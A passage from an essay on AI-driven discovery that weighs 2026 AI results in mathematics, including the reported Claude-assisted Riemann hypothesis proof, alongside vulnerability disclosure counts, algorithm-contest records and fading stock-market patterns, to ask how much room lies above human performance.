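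Organisations can also use patterns that none of their members could explain. Smith's own example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody knows how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. This also makes the process hard for anyone else to copy.

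Calling these laws causal is also a strong claim. Pearl's argument implies that a network that predicts plasma turbulence from past recordings may be wrong about what happens when engineers change the magnetic field. Predicting conversation is only weak evidence for causal cloud laws. DeepMind's network provides better evidence because it controlled plasma in an experimental reactor.

### Mathematics in 2026

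Mathematics is the hardest recent test of the idea that people have already found most of what is worth finding. Some of the cleverest people have worked on its famous open problems for decades, and solving them requires no new measurements.

In late 2025 the gains were still modest. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, thought an expert might have got any one of these results with a few months' work.

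On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with checkable answers, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the hardest tier, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. These figures may cover different tiers, but the increase is very large either way. The remaining 6% reflects the limits of this particular test, so it doesn't measure headroom. In June, Epoch AI had to correct 12 problems in the hardest tier and remove seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

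AI systems solved open math problems over the same months. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces these results back to May, when an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known question in geometry. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

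The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The zeta function is a formula whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. If they do, a simple formula for the number of primes below 10^24 is off by at most a few trillion, out of about 18 billion trillion. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after checking it with several independent programs.

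Few people had expected this. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI. Terence Tao had suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come around 2050.

### Old methods and new ideas

Several of these results combined known methods. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can develop an infinite speed. Before AI solved it, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built such flows by stacking infinitely many well-behaved layers. Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth, which the prize rules did not allow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the AI teams relied heavily on this method and added the missing step, a version with a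 smooth force. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, which cost several million dollars.

Claude's first advance towards the Riemann hypothesis also extended earlier research. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros keep at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says this proof combined many things that people had toyed with but not put together.

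Keating's first impression of the full Riemann proof was that its ingredients were completely different. In his announcement, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge traces the argument to a method that Stepanov had used for a simpler related problem. Nobody knew how to reproduce one essential feature of that method for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude did it with theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of them whose length grows with the square root of the numbers in question. The other main tools, listed in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), are also established. The chain was at least a surprising way to use old tools, and Alpöge calls one of the ideas that led to it new.

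Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, tried to measure how widely the proof draws on existing mathematics by sorting the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof was spread across the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. He writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. But he is not a mathematician, and he sorted the steps automatically from the names of files and results. Some of the breadth may also come from unnecessary steps. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has already cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000.

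James Maynard, also at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. Mathematicians were still working this out in early December. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but leaves out the proof of the arithmetic bound it depends on.

Either answer counts against premise 3. If the proof needed a new concept, machines can form concepts that people had missed. If it needed only old tools, existing mathematics was enough to prove its most famous conjecture, and thousands of experts had failed to find the right combination. Jones's model of recipes would predict this, since the number of combinations grows much faster than people can try them.

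A sceptic can still question the proof's value. Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, and someone who gave it a probability of 99% gained only about 0.015 bits by learning that it is. The proof also has no immediate practical use. Understanding why the hypothesis is true would be more valuable, but the proof has so far added little to that understanding. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) compares Alpöge to someone who took the right book off the shelf of an infinite library, and adds that the work on the hypothesis can now begin.

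### Whether discoveries have sped up

Famous successes don't show how fast a whole field is moving, so Cunningham and Rush collected counts of discoveries over time and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. The clearest acceleration was in computer security, where researchers look for flaws that an attacker could use.

| Vulnerabilities disclosed in | All of 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown |
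|---|---|---|
| cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

These figures measure the number of flaws found, not the harm they cause. Severe flaws generally increased less than minor ones. A security company quoted in the study found that disclosures rose by 45% in half a year, while the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used rose by 10%. Attacks can come months or years after a disclosure, so the number of flaws used may still rise to match. The surge may also be temporary, if a new kind of searcher is finding the flaws that are easy for it and the rest will soon be harder to find.

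In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush thought an acceleration was likely but hard to measure. New papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. In June, Brand (2026) had found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that papers did not seem to contain more results than before, and that errors in theorems had not become rarer since 2022. By mid-August, AI had helped to solve only three problems from the standard lists of open problems. That assessment is now out of date, because the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's 706 results and the Riemann hypothesis all came later.

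The third finding is the most useful to a sceptic. Cunningham and Rush followed seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including Stockfish, and saw no clear acceleration in any of them. In a contest to train a small image classifier fastest, an AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23%, which was not unusual by past standards. The record in the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia had not changed since October 2023. The work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows as a power of their size, and the best proven upper limit on that power had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010.

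People have worked on these problems for years, so the fishing-out effect may explain the lack of acceleration. But Cunningham and Rush offer other explanations. People have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws, and perhaps much less on these contests. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests that some of the progress was not made public.

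### Patterns that fade when people use them

Financial patterns can disappear, much as a vulnerability does once somebody fixes it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 characteristics that researchers had reported as predicting which shares would do well. For each one, they compared the returns from trading on it in three periods: the original study's sample period, the years between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication.

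Returns were 26% lower in the second period, before publication, and 58% lower in the third, after publication. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original data would have earned 7.4% in the second period and 4.2% in the third. The first drop is an upper limit on how much of the original return was coincidence, since traders had not yet read about the pattern. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it, moving prices and reducing the profit that was left.

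Jacobs and Müller (2020) repeated the exercise in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. If publication itself destroyed patterns, they should have faded elsewhere too. Trading in the other countries may be too expensive or difficult for investors to remove the patterns.

Traders use up patterns like these by profiting from them, while new companies, laws and habits create more. A much smarter trader could do very well for as long as the others were slower. If everyone had an equally good system, prices would reflect the patterns these systems could find, and each owner would earn little from having one. Returns to intelligence would then look small in every trader's account, even though any trader who went back to a weaker system would lose money.

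### Are the measured fields typical?

Almost all of this evidence comes from fields where a computer can score the result. Cunningham and Rush observe that single-number measures of scientific progress usually come from problems whose solutions are easy to check. Easy checking also lets developers train a system by trial and error, so the fields where room above human performance is easy to measure are likely to be the same fields where machines are good at surpassing humans. AI Impacts acknowledges that its best examples of machines crossing the human range are mostly board games.

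A second filter is that companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they tried without success. The AlphaEvolve test is more informative because its published results include its eight failures as well as its 23 improvements. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis also escapes this filter. People had named it as a warning sign decades in advance, so nobody can say that Anthropic picked it afterwards because it suited AI. This is a good answer to the charge of picking easy problems within mathematics, but it does not make mathematics typical of other work. Yudkowsky claims only that the methods should extend to anything that people can definitely test.

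In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no single scale on which to combine such results. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and fail surprisingly in others, as KataGo does within a single game. In their view, neither excellent results on one type of task nor an absurd mistake can settle whether an AI has a broad ability. Understanding AI similarly considers a world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

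A test can also hide room above human performance. Suppose a panel of radiologists writes the answer key for a test of scan reading and gets 5% of the scans wrong. A machine that read every scan correctly would score 95%, while one that copied the panel's mistakes would score 100%. In any field where human opinion is the standard, no system can score above human level, however much room there is. ARC-AGI-3's cap on efficiency creates a similar limit.

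Forecasting contests avoid this problem because forecasts can be checked against events. In these contests, machines have so far only matched the best people. Most everyday judgements have neither an answer key nor a later event to check them against. Smith's suspicion that nobody could be much better than Tao at choosing lunch may well be correct, but no existing test could confirm it.
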